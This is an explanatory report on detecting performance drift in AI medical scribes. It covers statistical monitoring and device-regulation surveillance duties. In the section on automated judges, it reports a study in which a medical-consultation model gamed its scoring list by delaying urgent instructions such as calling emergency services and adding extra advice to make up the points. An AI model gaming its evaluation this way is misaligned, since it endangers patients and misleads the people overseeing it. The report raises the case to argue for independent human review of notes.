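Performance drift is a change over time in an AI scribe's underlying error rate, whether the software, its inputs or its use has changed. Two samples of notes nearly always give slightly different error counts by chance, so a difference in counts alone doesn't establish drift. Drift can be an improvement, but the dangerous kind is a silent decline, in which every note still looks normal but more of them are wrong.

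For patients, the rate that matters is the share of signed notes with a serious error. For any one kind of visit, it is the product of two numbers:

share of signed notes with a serious error = share of drafts with one × share of those errors the clinician misses

A hospital's overall rate is the average of the rates for each kind of visit, weighted by how common each kind is. It can therefore rise when the mix of visits changes, even if the software stays the same.

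### Where drift comes from

One source of drift is a change in the inputs. For *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians who used a commercial scribe. Some blamed wrong medical terms on accents or unclear audio. Others said that when relatives, staff or interpreters were in the room, the scribe attributed their words or illnesses to the patient. If 2 per cent of ordinary visits and 6 per cent of interpreted visits produced a serious error, a hospital's overall rate would rise from 2.4 to 3.2 per cent as the share of visits needing an interpreter grew from 10 to 30 per cent.

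Covariate shift occurs when the inputs to a model change but the correct output for any given input does not. Changes in equipment can cause it. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered 498 breast X-ray systems in the UK and found that image-processing settings differed between machines and that software versions changed over time. The audit did not measure the effect on AI tools. For an AI scribe, the equivalent would be new microphones or a phone update that filters sound differently.

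The correct output for a given input can also change, which is known as concept drift. A surgeon told Guo's team that some insurers approve an operation only if the note records how many weeks of physiotherapy the patient has tried. If an insurer introduces that rule in June, a summary that would have been adequate in May is now incomplete, even though the scribe would write the same words.

Performance can also change when the vendor, or the company that supplies the vendor's language model, alters the system. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes "version drift", in which the provider keeps the same model under the same name but delivers it differently, from "product drift", in which the provider replaces or removes the model. A customer who sees only the name may not notice either. *Silent Updates* (2026) cites several studies of language models and other commercial AI services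 that changed substantially, often without notice to users. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives a radiology example in which researchers repeated the same examination questions after several months and GPT-4 chose a different answer 25.5 per cent of the time. Some of those changes may have been random variation or improvements, so the figure does not measure decline.

Finally, clinicians may change how they use the drafts, even if the drafts themselves stay the same. If 4 per cent of drafts contain a serious error and clinicians correct half of them, 2 per cent of signed notes will still contain one. If clinicians come to trust the scribe and correct only a quarter, 3 per cent will. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors who could edit AI-written answers to patients' questions changed only 34 of 144, and one left an answer alone because it was "not completely wrong".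 It is less clear that editing declines with experience. In *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* (2026), Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues found that Swedish clinicians spent a median of 93 seconds editing a note and that this did not fall significantly with continued use, though the figure excludes notes with no recorded editing.

### A decline that outcome records made visible

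The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm called CAN to identify patients at high risk of hospitalisation or death. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* found that between 2016 and 2021 CAN came to detect a smaller share of the patients who were later hospitalised or died, and to wrongly flag a larger share of the others. The changes were largest during the COVID-19 pandemic, when hospital use, laboratory testing and the mix of patients shifted suddenly. The drift also affected a measure of palliative-care quality that depends on identifying high-risk patients correctly.

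One cause was that the outcome became less common, which can make an unchanged algorithm less useful. For example, if 100 of 1,000 patients will be hospitalised or die within the period, an algorithm that flags 60 of them and 5 per cent of the other patients gives 105 warnings, of which 57 per cent are right. If only 70 patients will have the outcome, the same algorithm correctly flags 42 and wrongly flags about 47, so 47 per cent of its warnings are right. The researchers also pointed to changes in the patient characteristics that CAN uses.

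Researchers could see all this because the records contained the outcomes. Every prediction could eventually be compared with a correct answer, called a label, so nobody had to suspect the algorithm or complain about it first. Labels can also show that a tool is still working. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* describes a tool that predicts the results of blood cultures, which are laboratory tests for infection in the blood. A year of monitoring the predictions against the laboratory's results found no sign of drift.

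A scribe's note never acquires a label in this way, because the patient's later recovery or death doesn't show whether she mentioned a penicillin allergy in March. Someone has to create the label by comparing the note with the audio or a transcript. The Swedish scribe processes audio as it arrives and does not store it, so reviewers there have at best a transcript, which they can use to find errors in summarising but not words the speech recognition missed.

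### Why event reports cannot reveal a decline

Adverse-event reports offer a way to learn of errors without reviewing notes. The number a regulator should expect is a product of five factors:

expected reports = notes × serious-error rate × chance that an error causes harm × chance that someone traces the harm to the note × chance that they report it

In a hypothetical example, clinicians sign a million notes a month, one serious error in 10,000 harms a patient, and people trace and report 5 per cent of these harms (for instance, by tracing a quarter and reporting a fifth of those). The error rate then rises from 2 to 3 per cent.

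| Each month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with a serious error | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Patients harmed | 2 | 3 |
| Expected reports | 0.1 | 0.15 |

There are now 10,000 more seriously wrong notes every month, but the regulator receives only one report every six or seven months, compared with one every ten months before. Even at the higher rate, there is about a 17 per cent chance that a year passes without a report. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase from reports alone with the usual significance test, the regulator would need about 65 years of reports from before the change and another 65 from after it.

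These inputs are assumptions, and more favorable ones would make the change easier to detect. If one error in 1,000 caused harm and people reported half of the harms, the regulator could expect 10 reports a month before the change and 15 after it, and about eight months of data from each period would be enough to detect the change. But half is a very optimistic figure for harms that emerge months later and look like something else.

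An increase in reports would not establish drift either, because any of the five factors could have changed. If publicity about scribes raised the share of harms that people trace and report from 5 to 7.5 per cent, the expected number of reports would rise from 0.1 to 0.15 even if the notes had not changed. A fall in that share could also hide an increase in errors.

In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) do not expect adverse-event reports to be enough to monitor software that could report normal chest X-rays without a human reader. They suggest that radiologists re-read a random sample of the X-rays the software classifies as normal.

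### How many notes to review

The same approach would work for scribes. Reviewers would take a random sample of notes from each period, including notes nobody has complained about, and compare the error rates. The approximate number of notes they need from each period is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm, whether a rise or a fall, to 5 per cent when nothing has changed. The value 0.84 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change from p₁ to p₂, known as 80 per cent power. For a rise from 2 to 3 per cent, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) ÷ 0.0001, or about 3,800 notes.

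| Change in error rate | Notes per period | Hours per period, at five minutes a note |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 1,140 | 95 |
| 2% to 3% | 3,820 | 320 |
| 2% to 2.5% | 13,800 | 1,150 |

Detecting the one-point rise would therefore take two full-time reviewers a month in each period. Five minutes may be too little time to review a note. *For the record*, a review of ambient voice technology, cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes just to edit a draft. Listening to a 15-minute recording of each visit would bring the total to about 950 hours.

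The sample has to be this large whether the hospital writes 10,000 notes a month or a million. A national programme could manage it easily, but a clinic that writes 1,000 notes a month could not, unless it pooled its notes with others. If reviewers find only half of the serious errors, they are comparing 1 per cent with 1.5 per cent and need an even larger sample, about 7,700 notes per period. Reviewers must also apply the same standard in both periods, because the measured rate depends heavily on the reviewer.

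An overall average can also hide a severe problem in a small group. If interpreted visits are 5 per cent of the total and their error rate jumps from 2 to 10 per cent, the hospital's overall rate rises only to 2.4 per cent. Detecting that increase would take about 21,000 notes per period in a sample of all visits, but only about 135 in a sample of interpreted visits. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, found the same effect in simulated monitoring of AI-written answers. When quality fell in just one topic, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected the fall at any of three sampling rates, while one that tracked topics separately could. A hospital can monitor separately only the groups it has thought of in advance.

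### Changed data and worse performance

A hospital might look for cheaper signs of change before paying for reviews on this scale. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that it should use separate statistical tests to check whether the data differ from those of an earlier period and whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerable amount, set by the hospital in advance. They consider current monitoring sporadic and reactive, and cite a review which found that only 9 per cent of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

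Software can detect changes in a model's inputs by comparing two periods, without knowing any correct answers. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes how the Israeli health organisation Clalit did this with a model that predicts hospitalisation. In March 2023, Clalit's laboratories adopted a new kit for measuring LDH, an enzyme in the blood, and the results gradually moved away from those used to train the model. Clalit caught the change by monitoring the inputs.

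But a change in the data does not always worsen performance. The blood-culture tool kept its accuracy during the pandemic, although its patients included 328 with COVID-19, a disease absent from its training data. By contrast, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that a trial deployment of Google's mammography AI at 12 sites revealed a shift in the data, and that the researchers had to reset the score at which the system flags a scan. A test of the inputs alone cannot distinguish these cases. With enough data, it will also detect trivial differences. If visit lengths have a standard deviation of about eight minutes, 100,000 visits per period are enough to make a six-second change in the average statistically significant.

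Dolin and colleagues propose testing a model's performance when its input data change significantly, and then looking for the patients most affected. This order reduces the need for expensive labels, but it would be risky for an AI scribe. A vendor's update can make notes worse while the conversations stay the same, so a hospital that waited for the conversations to change before testing would miss the decline. Dolin and colleagues limit their argument to predictive models and say their framework does not yet cover generative ones.

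Scribes' outputs are worth monitoring as well. Guan and colleagues call this unsupervised monitoring because it compares a model's recent outputs with its earlier ones and doesn't require correct answers. If the average note listed 4.1 medicines last month and lists 3.6 this month, with similar patients, a reviewer should check whether the scribe has started leaving medicines out. Counting medicines takes almost no effort, but it wouldn't detect wrong doses if the number of medicines was right.

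### Checking repeatedly without constant false alarms

The sample-size formula assumes one comparison between two periods, but surveillance requires repeated comparisons. If a hospital tests every month at the 5 per cent level and nothing changes, it has about a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Testing more often increases that chance. Li simulated a common practice in which software repeats an ordinary significance test after every new observation. The repeated tests raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of the runs in which nothing had changed.

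Comparing each month only with the month before can miss gradual drift. An error rate that rises by a tenth of a percentage point a month goes from 2 to 3 per cent in ten months, but detecting the first increase, from 2 to 2.1 per cent, would require reviewing about 315,000 notes per month. The hospital needs a method that accumulates evidence over several months.

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, detects a change in the error rate by keeping a running score. To distinguish a 2 per cent error rate from a 3 per cent one, a reviewer adds 0.405 to the score for each note with a serious error and subtracts 0.010 for each note without one, never letting the score fall below zero. These changes are the natural logarithms of each result's probability at 3 per cent divided by its probability at 2 per cent. The score tends to fall when the error rate is 2 per cent and climb when it is 3 per cent,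 and the hospital investigates when the score crosses a chosen threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but slower detection.

In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) propose charts of this type for monitoring AI in health care. Statisticians have already applied a related sequential test retrospectively to deaths among the patients of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered many of them.

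A CUSUM chart can track only what the hospital has decided to count. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns what to look for as notes arrive. It starts with a small set of notes from before any change. As new notes arrive, the software picks a feature that may have become more common and places an imaginary bet that the next note will show more of it than the old notes do. The bets have no expected profit if nothing has changed, but the winnings grow if something has, and the software raises an alarm when they reach a set amount. With that amount at 1,000, the average wait for a false alarm should be at least about 1,000 notes. This guarantee is exact only as the starting set becomes very large, but 30 notes were enough in the experiments.

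The researchers tried this on scribe drafts and clinicians' edits from the rheumatology department of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), covering the 60 days before and after a known model update. Methods that adapted to the data detected the change substantially faster than methods with a fixed target. The update had made the drafts more concise and better organised, and many rheumatologists considered it an improvement. The alarm had correctly detected a change, but people had to work out whether the drafts had become better or worse.

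The method's sensitivity to rare errors is uncertain. In one of the paper's other tests, the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned atmosphere rose from 52 to 88 per cent. A rise in serious errors from 2 to 3 per cent would be far smaller, and if the errors were omissions, they could not be detected from the draft alone.

### Fixed reference recordings

A hospital can find out whether the scribe itself has changed by retesting it on the same recordings. The hospital would keep a set of recorded consultations, each with an agreed list of what the note must contain, run them through the scribe every month and after every known update, and count the errors. The patients, accents and microphones stay constant, so a worse result points to the software. Language models can produce different notes from the same recording, so the hospital should run each recording several times in every test.

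Repeating the same cases also reduces the number needed to detect a change. If an update introduces a serious error into 1.5 per cent of the notes and removes one from 0.5 per cent, the overall rate rises by one percentage point. Detecting that rise takes about 1,600 repeated recordings, compared with 3,800 different notes in each period. Building such a collection is still a lot of work, and a hospital with 100 recordings would detect only large changes.

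*AEGIS*, a proposed system for governing medical AI models that change over time, uses a fixed set of this kind, called the "Golden" dataset. In a demonstration with a sepsis-prediction model, the set contained data from 4,067 patients. Any new version of the model that detected less than 65 per cent of the sepsis cases in the set was rejected, and a separate score for changes in the data could trigger an alarm.

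A fixed set of reference recordings becomes less representative as the hospital's patients change, and it can't show whether clinicians still read the drafts. Abou Mrad and colleagues add that a sealed set of test cases stops being independent once its results start to guide revisions. A vendor that keeps tuning its scribe to the same 1,600 recordings may improve the score without improving other patients' notes. Reference recordings therefore have to supplement a random sample of current notes.

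### What edits can and cannot reveal

Many AI scribes already record how much clinicians edit each draft, so the edit rate is an attractive substitute for a paid review. If drafts get worse, clinicians should have to correct more.

Clinicians may edit less because the drafts are better or because they are catching fewer errors. At UCSF, clinicians made fewer edits to restructure notes and remove unnecessary material because the drafts had improved. In the earlier example, clinicians go from correcting half of the serious errors to correcting a quarter. Corrections fall from two per 100 notes to one, which would look like an improvement to a hospital that tracked only the edit rate, but the share of signed notes with a serious error rises from 2 to 3 per cent.

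Clinicians also edit for reasons other than correcting errors. Guo and colleagues interviewed clinicians who added details for billing, softened diagnoses to reduce legal risk and cut wordy passages. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) tries to separate edits that most clinicians would make to the same draft from those that reflect personal preference. The distinction is sensible, but an edit that most clinicians would make may not matter to the patient. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), physicians believed they had a clinically significant reason to edit in 40 per cent of cases, yet independent evaluators found no significant improvement in measures of care quality after the edits.

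Differences between clinicians can hide a change in the scribe's performance. In the notes that Taylor and colleagues studied, the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9 per cent for one physician to 69.3 per cent for another. The median was 8.3 per cent in family practice and 34.4 per cent in ear, nose and throat medicine. If a hospital extends its scribe from family practice to ear, nose and throat medicine, its overall edit rate will rise even if the software is the same. Comparing each clinician's edit rate with their own earlier rate would remove much of this effect.

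The data may also be incomplete. The vendor's edit figure was available for only 960 of the 7,545 notes in Taylor's study. Sanmark and colleagues excluded 138,196 notes that showed no editing time, because clinicians might have used them unchanged, edited them later in the record system or discarded them, which are very different outcomes for surveillance.

Whether monitoring detects a change can depend on the measure used. Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, studied 14 US emergency departments and found that clinicians typed 722 fewer characters in each AI-assisted note but spent about as long editing it. The hospitals introduced a new note template at the same time as the AI scribe. The researchers could account for the template because clinicians without the scribe used it too, but a simple before-and-after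 comparison would not have separated the effects of the two changes.

An abrupt change in editing is still worth investigating, especially if it begins on the same day for many clinicians. Reviewers would then have to check a random sample of signed notes, including unedited ones, to find out what the change means.

### When the automated judge changes

If a hospital uses an AI judge to review its notes, an update to the judge can change the results. The share of notes it flags depends on its own accuracy as well as the scribe's:

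share flagged = (share of notes with errors × share of those the judge detects) + (share of notes without errors × share of those it flags by mistake)

If 2 per cent of notes have a serious error and the judge detects half of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest, it flags about 2 per cent of all notes. A new version of the judge that detects 80 per cent of the errors and wrongly flags 1.4 per cent of the other notes would flag about 3 per cent of the same notes. The documentation system would seem to have declined when only the judge had changed. A change in the judge can also hide a real decline. If the true error rate rises to 3 per cent while the judge's detection rate falls from 50 to 34 per cent and its false-flag rate stays at 1 per cent, it still flags about 2 per cent of notes.

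A newer judge is not always better, either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive releases of one company's models as judges of general text and found no reliable improvement from one release to the next. Reversing the order of two answers still changed 14.7 per cent of the latest model's verdicts. Asking the same judge several times and taking a majority vote helped little, because the judge tended to repeat its mistakes.

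Li's solution is to have the current judge keep rescoring a fixed set of items, called anchors, that people have already scored. The scribe cannot affect the anchors, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones changes, the judge must have changed. The monitor attributes the main alarm to the judge if an anchor alarm occurs before it or within a set interval after it. Otherwise, it attributes the main alarm to the system under test, here the scribe.

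In Li's experiments, this method detected an unannounced change of judge model in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the system. When Li instead gave the judge stricter instructions, the method identified the cause in 110 of 120 runs. These tests used chatbot answers and short summaries, not clinical notes. If the system and the judge change at about the same time, the method attributes the result to the judge. This matters for scribes because a vendor that uses one company's model for both tasks might well upgrade them on the same day, and a real decline in its notes could then be mistaken for a change in the judge.

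Anchors also can't reveal errors that the judge has never been able to detect. Fox and colleagues found most AI judges little better than chance at detecting omissions, so a judge can stay perfectly stable while omissions increase. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe how this can happen when a vendor uses the judge to improve the scribe. If the vendor tries many versions of the scribe's instructions and keeps the one the judge scores highest, it favors versions whose errors the judge misses. In a study they cite, researchers trained a model for medical consultations to earn points on a scoring list. The model learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling the emergency services, and made up the lost points by adding extra advice.

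They recommend that clinicians also review a random sample of new notes, including notes the judge has passed, without knowing the judge's verdicts. In their example, the clinicians find more and more notes that leave out what the patient should do if chest pain returns, while the judge's scores stay the same.

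## What surveillance duties would require of a scribe vendor

Device law makes the manufacturer responsible for most of these checks. In one respect, the vendor of an AI scribe is better placed to do them than the maker of a pacemaker. Most scribes run as cloud services, so the vendor can count every draft its systems handle. That count gives the vendor a denominator for calculating error rates, which MAUDE lacks.

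That satisfies half of the fourth premise. The other half requires that each report can be tied to a version of the product, and the fifth premise requires that the vendor can investigate and correct faults. Both requirements are hard to meet when the product relies on another company's language model. The EU's Medical Device Regulation lists a manufacturer's duties in detail, so it is a good guide to what a vendor would have to do if its scribe were a device.

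### A plan and the data for it

Article 83 of the regulation requires the manufacturer to run a surveillance system for every device, in proportion to its risk. It must write a plan that names the indicators it will watch, the values that should prompt action, and the tools it will use to trace devices that need correcting. For a scribe, one indicator could be the share of notes that leave out a medicine the patient mentioned, measured every quarter in a random sample.

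The regulation requires the manufacturer to collect data actively rather than just wait for complaints. A large vendor can easily collect the sample of about 3,800 notes per period that a small clinic can't. A vendor that produces 500,000 notes a month needs only about one in 400 of its notes each quarter. But it also needs the matching transcripts or recordings, and it can measure only the drafts unless hospitals send back the signed notes.

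Few makers of AI devices in the United States seem to have such a surveillance plan. Dolin and colleagues (2025) cited a figure of 9 per cent for AI health tools registered with the FDA. Makers of the other 91 per cent must still handle complaints and report injuries. Unlike EU law, US law does not generally require a separate surveillance plan, though *From Bench to Bedside* (Solaiman, 2025) notes that the FDA's 2025 draft guidance discusses monitoring plans for detecting changes in data.

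Tracey Duffy, who heads the product quality division of Australia's regulator, the TGA, criticised scribe vendors at a Sydney conference in August 2026, after 12 months of discussions with them. The Medical Republic reports that she described a general lack of "post-market feedback" and of monitoring controls, including controls for foreseeable risks. She gave no figures, so the extent of the problem is unclear. Vendors that had never thought of their products as devices would have seen no reason to build a device manufacturer's monitoring system. Duffy added that the TGA could not make approval easier without ways to feed results back to developers.

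According to the TGA's *Digital Scribes*, a form for suppliers, one way to comply is to remove the features that make a scribe a device. Enforcement could therefore lead a vendor to remove its scribe's diagnostic suggestions and escape the surveillance duties without making its notes any more accurate.

### Complaints

Manufacturers must also record complaints, investigate them and decide which ones they have to report. With a cloud scribe, users can complain easily by pressing a button beside the draft. If they press it for one note in 200, a vendor with 500,000 notes a month receives 2,500 complaints a month. Reading them at five minutes each takes about 210 hours.

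A complaint form also needs space for free text, because a list of known errors will be incomplete. Fox and colleagues found a kind of error that fit no category in their scheme, which they had drawn from published ones. A clinician proposed a thumb splint, then immediately withdrew the idea and chose a wrist brace, but two of the three scribes recorded the splint as applied. The error was a missed change of mind rather than an invented treatment, since the clinician had mentioned the splint.

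### Trend reporting

Most errors in notes do not seriously injure anyone, so a decline in a scribe's accuracy will usually appear first as a rise in minor incidents. Article 88 applies to incidents that are not serious, such as malfunctions that injure nobody. Like the British rule on trend reporting, it requires manufacturers to report significant increases in the frequency or severity of incidents and lets them choose the statistical method.

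The manufacturer compares the incidents it has counted with the frequency it gave as foreseeable in its technical documentation and product information. It must report an increase if the increase is statistically significant, could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks, and involves actual or possible risks to patients that are unacceptable when weighed against the benefits. National authorities can assess a trend report themselves and order the manufacturer to act. Article 88 sets no deadline in days.

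Suppose a vendor normally produces 500,000 notes a month and receives 50 complaints about medicines missing from them. The number of complaints will exceed 64 by chance about one month in 40, so the vendor investigates whenever it does.

| What happens | Expected complaints a month | Chance of more than 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 50 | 2% |
| Omissions rise by half | 75 | 89% |
| Omissions rise by half, but users report a third fewer of them | 50 | 2% |
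| The omission rate is unchanged, but the number of notes doubles | 100 | Almost 100% |

The second row shows why trend reporting is attractive. Under the assumptions used earlier, adverse-event reports would have needed decades to reveal an increase of this size, whereas minor complaints would probably reveal it in a month because they are far more numerous. The vendor can avoid the false alarm in the last row by dividing complaints by notes, since it knows both numbers. The third row is more serious, because the complaints would not show that users had become less attentive. A vendor can avoid this problem only by also counting errors in a random sample of notes.

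The result also depends on how the vendor groups complaints. If it counts 500 complaints of all kinds together, the same rise in missing medicines takes the total to 525. A chart of the total with the same false-alarm rate would detect that rise in only about one month in five. Counting complaints about medicines, allergies, diagnoses and so on separately makes a rise easier to detect, but each extra count adds false alarms.

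Fox and colleagues' census could supply a starting list of categories. They used software to sort 563 of their 618 findings into 17 groups, such as invented patient identities and planned tests recorded as already done. But the number of groups ranged from 17 to 54 depending on the settings. A vendor would have to fix its categories before it started counting, because redrawing them later could create or remove a trend.

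Article 88 gives the manufacturer considerable control over whether a rise in errors counts as a trend. If a scribe makes a certain error in 2 per cent of notes and the vendor has declared 5 per cent foreseeable, the rate can more than double without exceeding the declared figure. A vendor that resets the figure after each release can also make each decline in performance part of the baseline. A notified body can challenge these choices for a scribe in Class IIa, but no outside body approves the plan before sale for one in Class I.

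Comparing risk with benefit is difficult too. The main benefit of a plain scribe is that clinicians spend less time typing, and the regulation gives no method for weighing saved hours against allergies missing from notes. A vendor could detect a significant rise in errors and conclude in good faith that it need not report the rise. Article 88 would therefore suit scribes much better if an outside body set the baseline and decided how large an increase mattered.

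### Periodic reports

Manufacturers of Class IIa devices must update a periodic safety report at least every two years, and those of higher-risk devices every year. The report must include sales volume, an estimate of the population using the device and, where practicable, how often people use it. EU law therefore already requires a denominator, which a cloud vendor could supply almost exactly. Class I manufacturers write a simpler report that authorities can ask to see.

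If a scribe vendor releases a new version every month, a two-year safety report covers 24 versions, and an average over that period could hide a few months of poor performance. Cuocolo and colleagues recommend that suppliers review their surveillance data every six to 12 months and present the results to the hospitals that use the product. They also want hospitals to be able to request combined performance data from all users, and suppliers to update their surveillance whenever they add a function. These proposals came from a vote of 14 experts in medical imaging, but none of the proposals depends on images. They are professional opinion and not evidence that the arrangement works.

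### Correcting the software and correcting the notes

When a manufacturer finds a dangerous fault, it must correct or withdraw the product and warn its users. Correcting or withdrawing a cloud-based scribe is easy, because the vendor can update the software for every customer on the same afternoon without having to collect any devices.

Faulty notes remain in patients' records after the vendor repairs the scribe. Suppose an update makes a scribe leave out a medicine in one note in 100, and the vendor repairs it after two weeks. At 500,000 notes a month, the faulty version would have written about 230,000 notes, of which about 2,300 would be missing a medicine. If the vendor still has the transcripts, it can run them through the repaired version and compare the new notes with the old ones. Otherwise it can only warn hospitals that some of their notes from those two weeks are wrong, without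 saying which.

A proper correction therefore includes finding and repairing old notes, which an ordinary software update doesn't do. Vendors release updates so often that they could easily treat a safety correction as routine maintenance. In the United States, a device manufacturer generally has 10 working days to tell the FDA about a correction it has begun in order to reduce a risk to health. For scribes, this duty matters more than the power to remove a product from the market, because hospitals and the regulator would learn from the report that there were old notes to check.

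### Which version wrote the note?

Device law identifies products by a unique device identifier, a code with one part for the model and another for the unit or batch. For software, the second part is the version number. The EU regulation requires software to display the code where users can easily find it. A change that affects performance, safety or the interpretation of data needs a new model code, and the regulation gives new or modified algorithms as an example. A minor bug fix needs only a new version number.

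Replacing a scribe's language model would probably count as modifying the algorithm. It is less clear whether rewriting the instructions to the same model would, although changing a few lines can affect every note.

Scribes on sale today fall well short of this. Fox and colleagues could obtain no version identifier from any of the three products they tested, though the vendors may well keep version numbers internally. The researchers could record only the date of each note. They collected 121 of the 565 notes in a pilot in June 2026 and most of the others between 9 and 11 August. If one of the vendors changed its software in July, that product's published error rate combines results from two versions.

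A fault can go unnoticed even when people report it if their reports omit the software version. This could happen when a vendor gives a new version to a tenth of its customers.

| | Notes | Complaints | Complaints per 100,000 notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last month, old version | 400,000 | 40 | 10 |
| This month, old version | 360,000 | 36 | 10 |
| This month, new version | 40,000 | 12 | 30 |
| This month, both versions | 400,000 | 48 | 12 |

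If the vendor doesn't know which version each complaint concerns, it has little reason to distinguish 48 complaints from the usual 40, since chance alone would produce at least that many in about one month in eight. If it does know, it can see that the new release has drawn 12 complaints where it would expect four. Chance alone would produce that many less than one time in 1,000, so the vendor has good reason to stop the release before the other customers receive it.

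The product's settings matter as well. In 53 of the errors recorded in Fox and colleagues' census, the note left out a diagnosis that the clinician had stated. All 53 came from a single product, and they appeared in both of the note templates the researchers used. Reports that named only "an AI scribe" would have made the omissions look like a general weakness of the technology, but grouping them by product and template suggests a fault in how one vendor lays out its notes.

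A vendor that keeps a log can look up which software version wrote a note, so the person complaining only has to identify the note. The EU's AI Act will require organisations using high-risk AI to keep their logs for at least six months. The patient in the earlier penicillin example had her reaction seven months after the consultation, when a log kept for only the minimum period could already have been deleted.

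### When the model belongs to someone else

Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer is the company that makes a device, or has it made, and markets it under its own name or trademark. A scribe may combine a language model from one company, computers rented from another and instructions written by the vendor. The vendor is the manufacturer if it sells the scribe under its own brand, but if a health-records company sells the same scribe under its own brand, that company is the manufacturer. The company that trained the language model normally has no device duties, because it supplies a general-purpose component with no stated medical purpose.

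The vendor is then responsible for a component it cannot inspect. Device engineers have long faced a smaller version of this problem, which they call software of unknown provenance, and the TGA's review of medical software gave it a separate heading. Chambers' *Ensuring healthy levels of AI regulation*, a law firm's summary of that review, notes that the definitions in Australian law may need to change to clarify who is responsible for an AI system's outputs. But Duffy said in August 2026 that the TGA did not intend to introduce new legislation.

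If the supplier changes the model without announcing it, the vendor's version number stays the same even though the system's notes change. The device identifier is still correct, but it can't be used to distinguish notes written before the change from those written after. A contract can reduce this risk by fixing the exact model and requiring notice of any change, but suppliers eventually retire old models, and the vendor must then switch by the supplier's deadline.

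A model's retirement also makes it harder for the vendor to correct faults. If notes get worse after the switch, the vendor cannot go back to the old model. It also cannot rerun an old recording through that model to find out why a note went wrong, so it has to rely on whatever it saved at the time, such as the transcript, the instructions and the raw draft.

Several vendors may use the same underlying model. If an update made that model more likely to omit allergies from notes, complaints could rise slightly at each of five vendors, with no single rise large enough to be significant. The combined rise might be noticeable, but a regulator can add up the complaints only if the reports include the name of the model, which a device identifier doesn't provide.

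The TGA now tells users that they need to review software updates that could change how a scribe functions. But hospitals can review only the updates that the vendor knows about and announces.

### Changes agreed in advance

A significant change to an authorised device may ordinarily need a new application to the regulator. A manufacturer can instead set out future changes in a predetermined change control plan when it first applies. The FDA expects the plan to describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

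For a scribe, the plan could allow the vendor to adopt a newer language model if serious errors occur in less than 3 per cent of notes from a fixed set of recordings. A small set can't reliably show that the model meets this limit. If the new model makes two errors in 100 recordings, its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 7 per cent. If it makes 32 errors in 1,600, the range narrows to between about 1.4 and 2.8 per cent, which is entirely below the limit.

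Such a plan would require the vendor to write down its test before seeing the results, keep evidence for each version and withhold any version that failed. The vendor would not have to wait months for permission to install an improvement.

But the plan covers changes that the manufacturer decides to make. It cannot cover an unannounced change by the model's supplier unless the vendor detects it, for instance by rerunning the test recordings every week. Solaiman observes that device rules have usually covered "locked" algorithms, which always give the same result for the same input, and that algorithms that learn during use are harder to regulate. A scribe may fit neither category, because its model may learn nothing from the hospital's patients and still write two different notes from one recording.

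Generative software is also harder to test than software with a few possible answers, such as a tool that marks fractures, because a scribe can write almost anything. The FDA devoted the second day of a November 2024 advisory meeting to monitoring generative products after sale. In the FDA's transcript, *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), the chair, cardiologist Ami Bhatt, says that the agency has monitored drugs and devices before, "but generative AI is different".

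Finally, a vendor needs a regulator to agree the plan with. A vendor that sells a plain scribe in the United States without FDA authorisation has no application to attach the plan to.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The AI Act places monitoring duties on the providers of "high-risk" AI systems. An AI system that is a medical device is high-risk only if a notified body has to assess it, according to the *FAQ on Interplay between MDR/IVDR and the AI Act* (2025), guidance endorsed by the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group. The Act also treats some uses, such as triaging emergency patients, as high-risk whatever their status under device law, but writing clinical notes is not one of them.

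| Type of scribe | Surveillance under EU device law | Articles 72 and 73 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| No medical purpose | No | No |
| Ordinary Class I software | Yes | No |
| Class IIa or higher | Yes | Yes, once they apply |
| Made and used by a hospital under the in-house exemption | The hospital must review its experience and correct faults | No |

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. For a Class IIa scribe, this largely repeats the device regulation, and the MDCG encourages manufacturers to combine the paperwork. The Act's logging rule, which requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, may be more valuable. But it doesn't specifically require the log to name the version of an outside language model, so a vendor could comply and still be unable to trace a change made by its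 supplier.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. For medical devices, this duty covers only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, because device law already covers injuries. A vendor would therefore report a missed allergy through the device system. Article 73 could apply if a scribe worked so badly for people with a particular accent that it amounted to unlawful discrimination.

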